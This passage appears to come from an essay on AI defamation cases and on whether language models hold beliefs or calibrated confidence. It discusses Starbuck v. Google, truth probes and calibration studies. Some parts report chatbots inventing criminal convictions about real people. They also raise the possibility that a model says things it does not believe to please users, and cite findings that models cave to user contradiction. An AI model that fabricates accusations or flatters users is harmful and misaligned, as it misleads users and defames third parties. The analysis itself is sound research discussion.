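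Cason's words about having a way of knowing could become important if companies start to measure confidence routinely, because a company that ran a reliable truth probe on every answer would arguably have a way of knowing that a particular answer was probably false. But the score of 0.30 in a log that nobody read would resemble the news stories in the *Times*'s own files, which the Supreme Court did not treat as the newspaper's knowledge. The accountant could probably make better use of the log in a negligence claim, by arguing that a reasonable company would have acted on low scores. Walters failed to provide this kind of evidence about precautions.

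### Bringing knowledge home to people at Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements produced by its AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault and reports of criminal convictions. He says that the tools invented all of them and that he had warned Google before they were produced. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

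The decision came at a much earlier stage than the one in *Walters*, before either side had obtained evidence from the other. Delaware's test for dismissal is unusually easy for a plaintiff to pass. The judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw every reasonable inference in his favour and let the claim go ahead if success is possible, even if improbable. Federal courts require more, because the claim must be plausible. At trial Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, but in his complaint he could allege it in general terms. Adams wrote that the court meant to convey "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) also discusses these permissive pleading rules in connection with the case.

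Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he must prove actual malice. Adams applied the rule from *Sullivan* that this state of mind must be "brought home" to the people at Google responsible for the publication. Showing that Google as an organisation was malicious is not enough.

This requirement can be hard to meet when knowledge is spread across a company. Suppose the accountant writes to the chatbot's developer, enclosing a certificate that she has no criminal record. A lawyer at the company reads her letter and learns that the accusation is false, but doesn't know how to stop the model from repeating it. An engineer knows how to block the answer but never sees the letter. The executive who approved the chatbot's release knows only that it sometimes makes things up. If a court could combine what these employees know, the company would know that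 it was publishing a falsehood and how to prevent it. But under the rule that Adams applied, the accountant has to find at least one person who was responsible for the publication and had the guilty state of mind.

Google made a similar point about Starbuck's warnings, arguing that his notices of 31 July and 12 August 2025 had reached its legal department and not the engineers responsible for the AI's output. Adams found little precedent on how the rule applies to AI, and remarked that running such tools is "certainly a team effort". The judge was not convinced that the people responsible for policing the output were all outside the legal department. The notices might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the right people, who might have done nothing although they could have acted. The court had not seen the notices.

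Both notices predate all 22 statements, the earliest of which is from 14 August, so they could have warned Google only about earlier versions of the same claims. A newspaper editor who reprints an article after receiving a correction knows exactly which sentence is wrong. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and after a complaint about one invented conviction it may invent another in a different year. A notice gives a company much more specific knowledge than OpenAI had about Walters, but the company still can't predict from it what the model will write next. If the notices turn out to be vague, or to concern other falsehoods, Starbuck may struggle to show that anyone had serious doubts about these particular statements.

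He also relied on earlier warnings to Google. In December 2023 and February 2024, he had complained publicly about false statements by Bard, an earlier chatbot that Google later combined with Gemini, and had tagged Google and several of its senior people. A Google employee had corresponded with him about the problem. Google argued that these complaints concerned a different product and statements he was not suing over. Adams declined to disregard the complaints, partly because the two products might share a design, but did not decide how much they proved.

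James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, makes a comparable argument about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. He says they falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. His amended complaint, filed that October, alleges that the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he told Google they were wrong.

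According to Bot Mutiny, Keene also alleges that one of the summaries cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, when the Wikipedia article did not say that. If this is right, it could help him prove carelessness without finding anyone at Google who doubted the claim. A company can automatically compare a summary with the page it cites, before anyone complains and without knowing anything about the person concerned. A low score from such a comparison would also be easier to explain to a jury than a truth-probe score, because jurors could read both texts themselves.

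Plaintiffs elsewhere may not need to show what anyone at the company knew. According to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), a German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is contesting the ruling. If courts hold companies liable for such text regardless of fault, as the common law of defamation traditionally did with human publishers, a company could not escape liability by proving that its model had been 95% confident. The measurement would then be useful mainly for catching errors before publication.

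### The chatbot's alleged admissions

Starbuck's complaint also relies on output from Google's AI about itself. He alleges that it admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" designed to damage people Google's executives disagreed with politically. He uses the number to show that other people saw the false statements, as every defamation plaintiff must, and the alleged bias to show actual malice. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls this a "sensational" theory, borrowing the judge's word.

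Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe both that its AI routinely says false things about him and that it told the truth when its statements helped his case. Google also suggested that he had used his questions to manipulate the chatbot into making the statement about bias. Adams answered that the court could not assume, before any evidence, that the AI never told the truth. For all the court knew, the AI might keep track of its users and have counted them correctly. It might also be able to examine its own programming, and might have found that Google engineered it to defame people like Starbuck and reported this accurately. Adams found only that the court could not rule out these possibilities at this stage, not that they were likely.

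Adams's answer to Google's objection was logically good, since a witness who lies about many things may still tell the truth about one. But the objection has considerable force as a point about evidence. If a source makes up criminal convictions, we have little reason to accept its other claims without independent support. The way a language model works adds to the doubt. A model can write "2,843,917" token by token, just as the accountant's chatbot wrote "95%", without drawing on any record of users. To give the true figure, it would need access to Google's records, or the figure would have to be in its training text or the conversation.

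The number's precision also makes it more persuasive than it should be. When a person gives an exact figure, listeners tend to assume somebody counted, but a model can produce an exact seven-digit figure as easily as the word "millions".

The alleged bias raises a similar problem. Training changes a model's weights, but it doesn't ordinarily give the model an account of why executives made their decisions. The model may have learned from its training text that people often accuse technology companies of political bias, and could have repeated the accusation when a user pressed it. Experiments can partly settle whether models report accurately on themselves, but even a model that could report on some of its own activations would not thereby have information about what its makers intended.

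Starbuck can test both claims without relying on the chatbot. In discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, Google's logs may show how many people received false statements about him, if the company kept them. Emails and design documents may show whether anyone set out to harm his reputation. He will hardly need the chatbot's statements if these records support the claims, and a jury would have little reason to believe the chatbot over records that don't. The alleged admissions may have been most useful in helping him get as far as discovery.

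It is also unclear whether the chatbot's statements were Google's admissions. A statement normally counts as a company's admission because someone entitled to speak for the company made it. Starbuck could reply that his case treats all the chatbot's words as Google's, and that Google cannot disown only the sentences that hurt it in court. But a company can publish words without vouching for them. If the 1960 advertisement in the *Times* had said something about the newspaper itself, nobody would say that the *Times* had admitted it by publishing the advertisement. Whether a jury may hear the chatbot's statements is a separate question under the rules of evidence.

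Even if a jury heard and believed them, they would be evidence of what people at Google had done. Adams was willing to suppose that the AI "knows" how Google designed it, but that knowledge would help Starbuck only by showing that individuals at the company had meant to harm him. In *Walters* too, the judge asked what anyone at OpenAI could have known. In *Quoine*, the majority considered Boonen's state of mind rather than the program's, and Mance considered that of an imagined trader. No court in these three cases treated the computer's internal state as the belief of the company that used it.

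The accountant would therefore be asking a court for something new if she offered the truth-probe score of 0.30 as proof that the company believed the accusation was false. So would the company if it offered the chatbot's 95% as its own honest belief. Courts do attribute responsible employees' knowledge to their company, and a judge might one day extend that rule to a model. But the judge would first have to decide whether the model, like an employee, has beliefs that can be attributed to the company.

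## Does a language model have anything that counts as a belief?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and a judge deciding whether the chatbot believed anything about the accountant would need different evidence depending on which of them is right.

### Three accounts of belief

According to representationalists, a belief is an internal state that stands for some fact and has suitable effects on what its owner thinks and does. For instance, when an employee reads the accountant's letter, something in her brain represents the enclosed certificate as genuine and leads her to forward the letter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view. If representationalists are right, the judge should consider the chatbot's activations, and a truth probe is at least the right kind of tool for examining them.

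Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. On his view, to have the belief is to have these tendencies, whatever goes on in the brain, much as to be an extravert is to act and react like one.

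Some of these are tendencies to have feelings, so Schwitzgebel counts a system without consciousness as at best a borderline believer. He expects people to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, so he defines a substitute, "belief*", which does not require conscious experience. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so, uses the fact to answer other questions, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, and maintains it until it encounters evidence against it. By this test, the chatbot does not believe* that the accountant has a conviction, because it mentioned one in only four of ten runs.

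Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs, as *AI Wellbeing* points out, so other interpretationists add further conditions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the idea to a model that uses a new name for something. The model can't have copied that use from anyone, and we can explain it more easily by supposing that the model has beliefs and intentions than by describing its computations.

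An interpretationist judge would want to read many of the chatbot's conversations. She would probably conclude from the ten runs that the chatbot has no settled belief about the accountant and is guessing.

### When is an internal signal a belief?

Suppose the judge is a representationalist, and the accountant's lawyer offers the truth-probe score of 0.30. The score helps only if the probe measures something that functions as a belief inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for this, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

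| Condition | What it requires | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Being mostly right about facts the model should have learned | "Paris is the capital of France" scores as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | The two statements get similar scores |
| Coherence | Consistency across rewordings and logical combinations | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same score | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score as true |
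| Uniformity | Working the same way on every subject | One probe works for both cities and numbers | A probe that works for numbers fails for cities |
| Use | Affecting what the model writes | Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and it stops recommending an umbrella for a rainy day | The model recommends the umbrella as before |

None of these conditions is enough alone. A model could represent what most Westerners believe without believing it, and that representation would look accurate on almost any list of settled facts and be fairly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein had also found in previous work that early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Use is hard to test because researchers rarely know enough about how a model produces its text to say what a change of belief should do.

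Uniformity matters most in the accountant's case. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know and expect the model to know, such as those about capital cities. To rely on the probe's score for an obscure person's record, they have to assume that the model represents truth the same way in both cases.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. They saw the philosophical appeal, since a developer controls what a model reads and could trick it into terrible beliefs that its evidence still supported. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and better explains why models succeed. This is sensible for their purposes, but it means a signal could meet all four conditions without showing that the model had good grounds for accusing the accountant.

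### Representing the world and acting on it

Beliefs combine with desires to produce action. For example, a person who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Their argument about representation relies on a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the board. Researchers trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered those activations, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Its internal states therefore carried information about the board and affected its output, as two common theories of representation require.

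Goldstein and Levinstein take three further requirements from other theories. The system should reason with its representations in recognisable ways, the representations should mirror the structure of what they represent, and some process like natural selection should have shaped them. As evidence of structure, they cite a model whose activations for place names formed a recognisable map. They compare training, which favours weights that reduce error, to natural selection. They acknowledge evidence that the Othello model relies partly on a patchwork of narrow rules, but conclude that language models represent the world.

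That conclusion doesn't help much with the accountant. The moves of an Othello game determine the position on the board, but a few directory entries don't determine whether someone has a criminal record. A model can represent much of the world well and still lack the information to represent whether she has one.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's actions show that it has beliefs. A chatbot mostly produces text, but they see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack beliefs. Models that work as coding agents also break a task into steps, test the results and revise their plans, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh. Training may also have produced competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

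If the client had also asked the chatbot for a shortlist, and it had left the accountant off because of the supposed criminal conviction, that would be better evidence of a belief than one sentence.

### Prediction, role-play and wording

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least sometimes, as a by-product. Predicting the next word in a physics textbook might likewise be easier for a system that represents some physics.

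Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the employee's decision to forward the letter without mentioning beliefs, but we would not conclude that she had none. They also point out that "it predicts the next word" fits any output, so it does not help anyone foresee what a model will do, whereas an explanation in terms of beliefs does.

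The prediction argument has more force against models' statements about themselves. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain a model's reports of having experiences. The chatbot's "95%" may have a similar explanation, because people often write that they are 95% sure of something.

Role-play raises another difficulty. A model writing a crime reporter's column for a novel will confidently accuse people, and nobody would think it believes the accusations. If its ordinary answers are also a kind of performance, and a small change in the prompt can produce a different character, it is hard to say what the model itself believes. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss work by Shanahan and others on this point, call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but they suggest two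 replies.

One view is that each conversation contains a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this. They had two models write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. On this view, four of the accountant's ten runs might each contain an agent that believes she is guilty, and the client happened to get one of those four runs. A court would then have to decide whether a belief that existed only in that conversation could count as the company's.

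The other reply is that a model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve that goal. The chatbot would then have beliefs but would not always be honest about them. If it told the client about a criminal conviction only because a dramatic answer seemed welcome, we could not say that it believed the accusation.

Sceptics also point to answers that change with the wording of a question. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, so the tutor begins to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. They reply that such failures can have causes other than a lack of understanding. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters. People make similar mistakes. When asked how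 many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" even though they know the story is about Noah.

Smolin and Wilder tested how far wording matters. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If the model has a degree of belief $z$ about the case, that one number should predict all 16 responses. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed

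$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each prompt, keeping $\beta$ above zero so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They then inferred $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

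Some of the prompts described the same choice in different terms. A model might be told to say "yes" if the probability was above one third, asked whether to take a bet that won two points or lost one, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who maximised the expected result would switch from "no" to "yes" at the same degree of belief each time. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take the bet, but the strongest models were largely consistent.

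This is good evidence that the objection from wording has weakened as models have improved. But the prompts supplied the patient's details, the transcript of the game or the design of the experiment, while the accountant's client gave the chatbot little more than a name. A model that forms a coherent view of the evidence in its prompt may still have no view about a person it has barely read about. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results show belief.

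### What the 0.62 measures

AI researchers often report how confident a model is, as if they had measured its credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers generally mean these reports literally. It also argues that models may plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if they do, it argues, current techniques may fail to track those credences, in which case the reports are generally false.

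To support the claim about meaning, they point out that researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence and worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some real confidence to report. On whether credences exist, they note that probes can use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true with better than chance accuracy. But the same predictions would be possible if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth. Even a state that did work like a belief might not come in degrees.

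Their doubts about technique apply to three of the investigator's four readings. A single stated confidence is partly a matter of luck, because the model samples it from several figures it could have given. Agreement across runs depends on settings outside the model's weights. One is temperature, a number $T$ that makes sampling more predictable when low and more varied when high. If the model gives token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, its probability is

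$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose the 0.62 probability for "convicted" was calculated at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative was "cleared", at 0.38. The probability of "convicted" rises to 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.56 at a temperature of 2, although the model has no new information about the accountant. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 may be a principled choice, because developers typically use it in training. But they see no established reason why the share of runs giving an answer should match the model's credence in it.

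A more basic problem is that a token probability concerns the next piece of text, whereas a credence concerns a proposition, such as that a court convicted the accountant. In these invented cases, two chatbots give "convicted" the same probability after "A court".

| Chatbot | "convicted" | "found" (her guilty) | "cleared" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure how to phrase the accusation | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
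| Unsure whether she is guilty | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that is uncertain about its phrasing puts 95% of the probability on words that lead to the accusation, while the one that is uncertain about the facts puts 65% on them. An investigator who saw only the 0.62 could not tell the two chatbots apart.

The figure also depends on the context. The investigator could replace the accountant's name with an invented one and run the sentence again. If "convicted" still got about 0.62, the number would mostly reflect the opening words rather than anything about the accountant. In a crime novel, "convicted" might get 0.9, and no one would treat that as a credence about a real person. A single token probability can mix these influences in unknown proportions.

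An obvious repair is to ask "Did a court convict her of fraud?" and read off the probability of "Yes". Suppose this is 0.40. Keeling and Street object that "Sure" or "Absolutely" would mean the same, so we should add those words, which might bring the total to 0.45. Some of the remaining probability goes to irrelevant words. To exclude them, we can divide by the total for all the words that mean yes or no:

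$$\text{credence}=\frac{P(\text{yes words})}{P(\text{yes words})+P(\text{no words})}.$$

If the words for "no" total 0.30, the result is 0.60. But this calculation discards words such as "possibly" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the accusation. If "possibly" had a probability of 0.15, it would not be obvious how to combine that with the 0.45 for "yes". Asking "Is it true that a court convicted her of fraud?" instead could change every number. The investigator would have 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 from one question, and no agreed reason to call any of them the model's credence.

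Smolin and Wilder avoid some of this trouble by treating each response as a noisy measurement of an underlying state. They also found that a capable model's stated probability was a better measurement than Keeling and Street's argument would suggest. For the best models, this one answer achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of an estimate based on all the other responses. But Smolin and Wilder want a number that predicts behaviour, while Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause it. A predictive number could be enough for a court that cared only about what the chatbot was likely to do.

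### Could something less than belief be enough?

Schwitzgebel recommends attributing belief* to a machine whenever that description is good enough for the purpose at hand. In law, evidence about belief can be used to blame or excuse a speaker, and a state that falls short of belief is more useful for blaming than for excusing.

A speaker who publishes despite serious doubts is at fault because he had a warning that the statement might be false and went ahead anyway. Such a warning need not be a belief. A hotel manager who ignores a smoke alarm is to blame for what follows, even though the alarm has no beliefs. The truth-probe score of 0.30 could serve as a warning in the same way if low scores reliably accompanied false accusations and someone who could have stopped the answer saw the score. It would not matter whether the model was conscious or had desires, or whether the probe also worked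 on statements about geography.

An excuse requires more. The man who repeated the accusation can say that he honestly believed it, and if he did, he was not trying to deceive the client. An alarm can't hold an honest belief, so its silence supports the hotel manager's excuse only if he had good reason to trust it. A company that cited its model's high confidence would likewise have to show why its staff were entitled to rely on that number, starting with how often the model is right when its confidence is high.

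## Does a model's confidence track whether it is right?

To find out how often a model is right at a given level of confidence, researchers ask it hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. They record a confidence for each answer, mark the answer right or wrong, and compare the confidences with the marks. The result depends on where they get the confidence, how they score it, and which questions they ask.

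### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the share of right answers in each bin with the mean confidence there. For $n$ answers, of which $n_b$ fall in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

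The Brier score needs no bins. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. In an invented test, models A and B each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives 90% to six answers, all of them right, and 60% to the other four, only one of which is right.

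| Score (invented test) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Model B's ECE is $0.6\times|1-0.9|+0.4\times|0.25-0.6|=0.20$. Its Brier score is $(6\times0.01+0.16+3\times0.36)/10=0.13$, where the three terms are for the six right answers at 90%, the one right answer at 60% and the three wrong answers at 60%.

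Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Someone who checked only model B's four 60% answers would find all three of its errors. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) warn that ECE does not capture discrimination at all.

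Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If we relabel model B's 90% as 100% and its 60% as 25%, its ECE on these ten questions falls to zero and its AUROC stays at 0.93, though we would need new questions to test whether the new labels stay accurate. Relabelling model A's 70% could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score reflects both properties, and it rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 0.95 gives about 0.27.

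### Token probabilities before and after later training

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence in each answer by the token probability of that answer's letter. Calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Using letters helped because a model answering in words could split its probability between two versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

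When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This matters for the accountant because the correct answer to a question about her convictions is a kind of "none of the above".

Kadavath and colleagues also had models rate their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question again with its answer as a proposal, and measured the probability it gave to "True". Without worked examples, these ratings were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Showing the model twenty examples helped, mostly by improving calibration rather than AUROC. Showing it several other answers it had given to the same question also helped, at least when the answers were short.

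These were mainly models straight from pretraining. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions from a widely used test of academic subjects to compare GPT-4 before and after its later training. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but OpenAI wrote that the later training "hurts calibration significantly". Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage in models trained on human preferences, but recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it. This suggests that much of the damage was exaggerated confidence, which is easier to correct than a loss of discrimination.

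A letter is one token, but a chatbot's answer is usually a sentence or more. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

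Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce its prediction errors, so pretraining should make this easy correction. But the model can make the shift only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons step by step often cannot, and later training optimises for goals other than prediction. In their tests, both reasoning and later training made calibration unreliable. Most chatbots have had such training and many also reason before answering, so we cannot assume that the accountant's 4 runs out of 10 mean a 40% chance of a conviction.

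A related measure, semantic entropy, takes every group of answers into account. If $q_k$ is the share of runs in group $k$,

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k,$$

and a higher value means that the answers are more scattered. If the accountant's six other runs all report a clean record, $H$ is 0.67. If they tell six different stories, $H$ is 1.75. In the first case the model's usual answer is that she has a clean record, and the client happened to get a minority answer. In the second, the accusation is the most common answer, with a confidence of 40%. An investigator who reports only "4 of 10" leaves out this difference.

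### Asking the model

Later training can make a model's token probabilities less reliable, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, including instructions to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues compared chatbots' stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement. On questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, both measures were poorly calibrated, at 0.350 and 0.445. When they asked for four possible answers with a probability for each, the ECE for stated confidence on these questions fell to 0.198.

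ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran a similar test on 15 commercial models, which newer releases have since overtaken. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

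| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed every time and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best models did about as well as the volunteer, though a single person is a weak basis for comparing models with humans. Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than models from the previous generation, so newer models were not always better.

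The models usually gave a probability of 25% on the unknowable questions, so they seem to have detected that they were guessing. A chatbot that can do this might also have reported that it had no information about the accountant. But a question about a kiosk on a particular day is plainly unanswerable, while a question about someone's professional record looks like one whose answer somebody could look up. The test also required a probability every time, which chatbot users rarely request.

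Smaller open models often state high confidence whatever they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each mathematics problem from three such models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and even for wrong answers, stated confidence clustered at a few high values. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for right answers minus a Brier penalty. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

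Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence values it tries, which are almost never low. It can therefore improve its average calibration by shifting between a few high numbers without learning which answers are less likely to be right. When they first trained the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, the later training improved both calibration and discrimination.

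Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to what a model does next. *Certainty robustness* (2026), which tests whether models keep their answers when a user challenges them, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, yet was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction by a user. If the chatbot apologised after the accountant told it that it was wrong, the apology would therefore be weak evidence that it had doubted the accusation earlier.

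### The same answer, measured differently

These comparisons seem to favour stated confidence for chatbots, but part of the difference may come from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability.

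The researchers calculated token probability for the same answers in one version with only the question as the prompt, and in another with the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, which included a request for a probability. They used the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, the same calculation that gave 0.77 for the accusation against the accountant. With only the question, the average token probability was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568. With the full prompt, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both versions, so on average it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did with only the question, but less well with the full prompt.

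Kim and Kang found that, with the bare question, the ECE of stated confidence and that of token probability differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the prompt moved that difference by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself. The better of the two signals changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear results. Most of the shift came from changes to the instruction, so even two prompts that do not mention confidence can lead to opposite conclusions. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion weights, also showed the effect, but the study did not cover commercial chatbots or long answers.

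The rule for marking answers also affects the difference in ECE. Requiring an exact match with the official answer, instead of accepting close variants, changed that difference by 0.181 for the bare question but by only 0.005 for the full prompt. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the complete prompt, the marking rule and a measure of discrimination alongside ECE. For a model's own answer, they recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced it. The accountant's investigator would need the client's exact conversation, including any hidden instructions from the chatbot's provider.

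Stated confidence has the same weakness. In Tian and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's ECE on trivia questions was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when the researchers asked for its confidence in a second message, as the accountant's investigator did. The wording of an answer can also matter, even when its content stays the same. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative form on the official list, but only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

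A carefully written prompt can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge texts written by other models, for example by checking whether they were faithful to a source. His prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both for and against before deciding. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Among recent GPT models, confidence stated in this way also did better than token probabilities on the more subjective tasks. Unlike the accountant's chatbot, however, Hsiao's models were given a text to judge.

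Hsiao also found that outsiders often cannot obtain token probabilities. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and Google withdrew them for Gemini with version 3.1 Pro. An investigator without the company's help might therefore have been unable to obtain the 0.62 figure.

### The signal inside and the number stated

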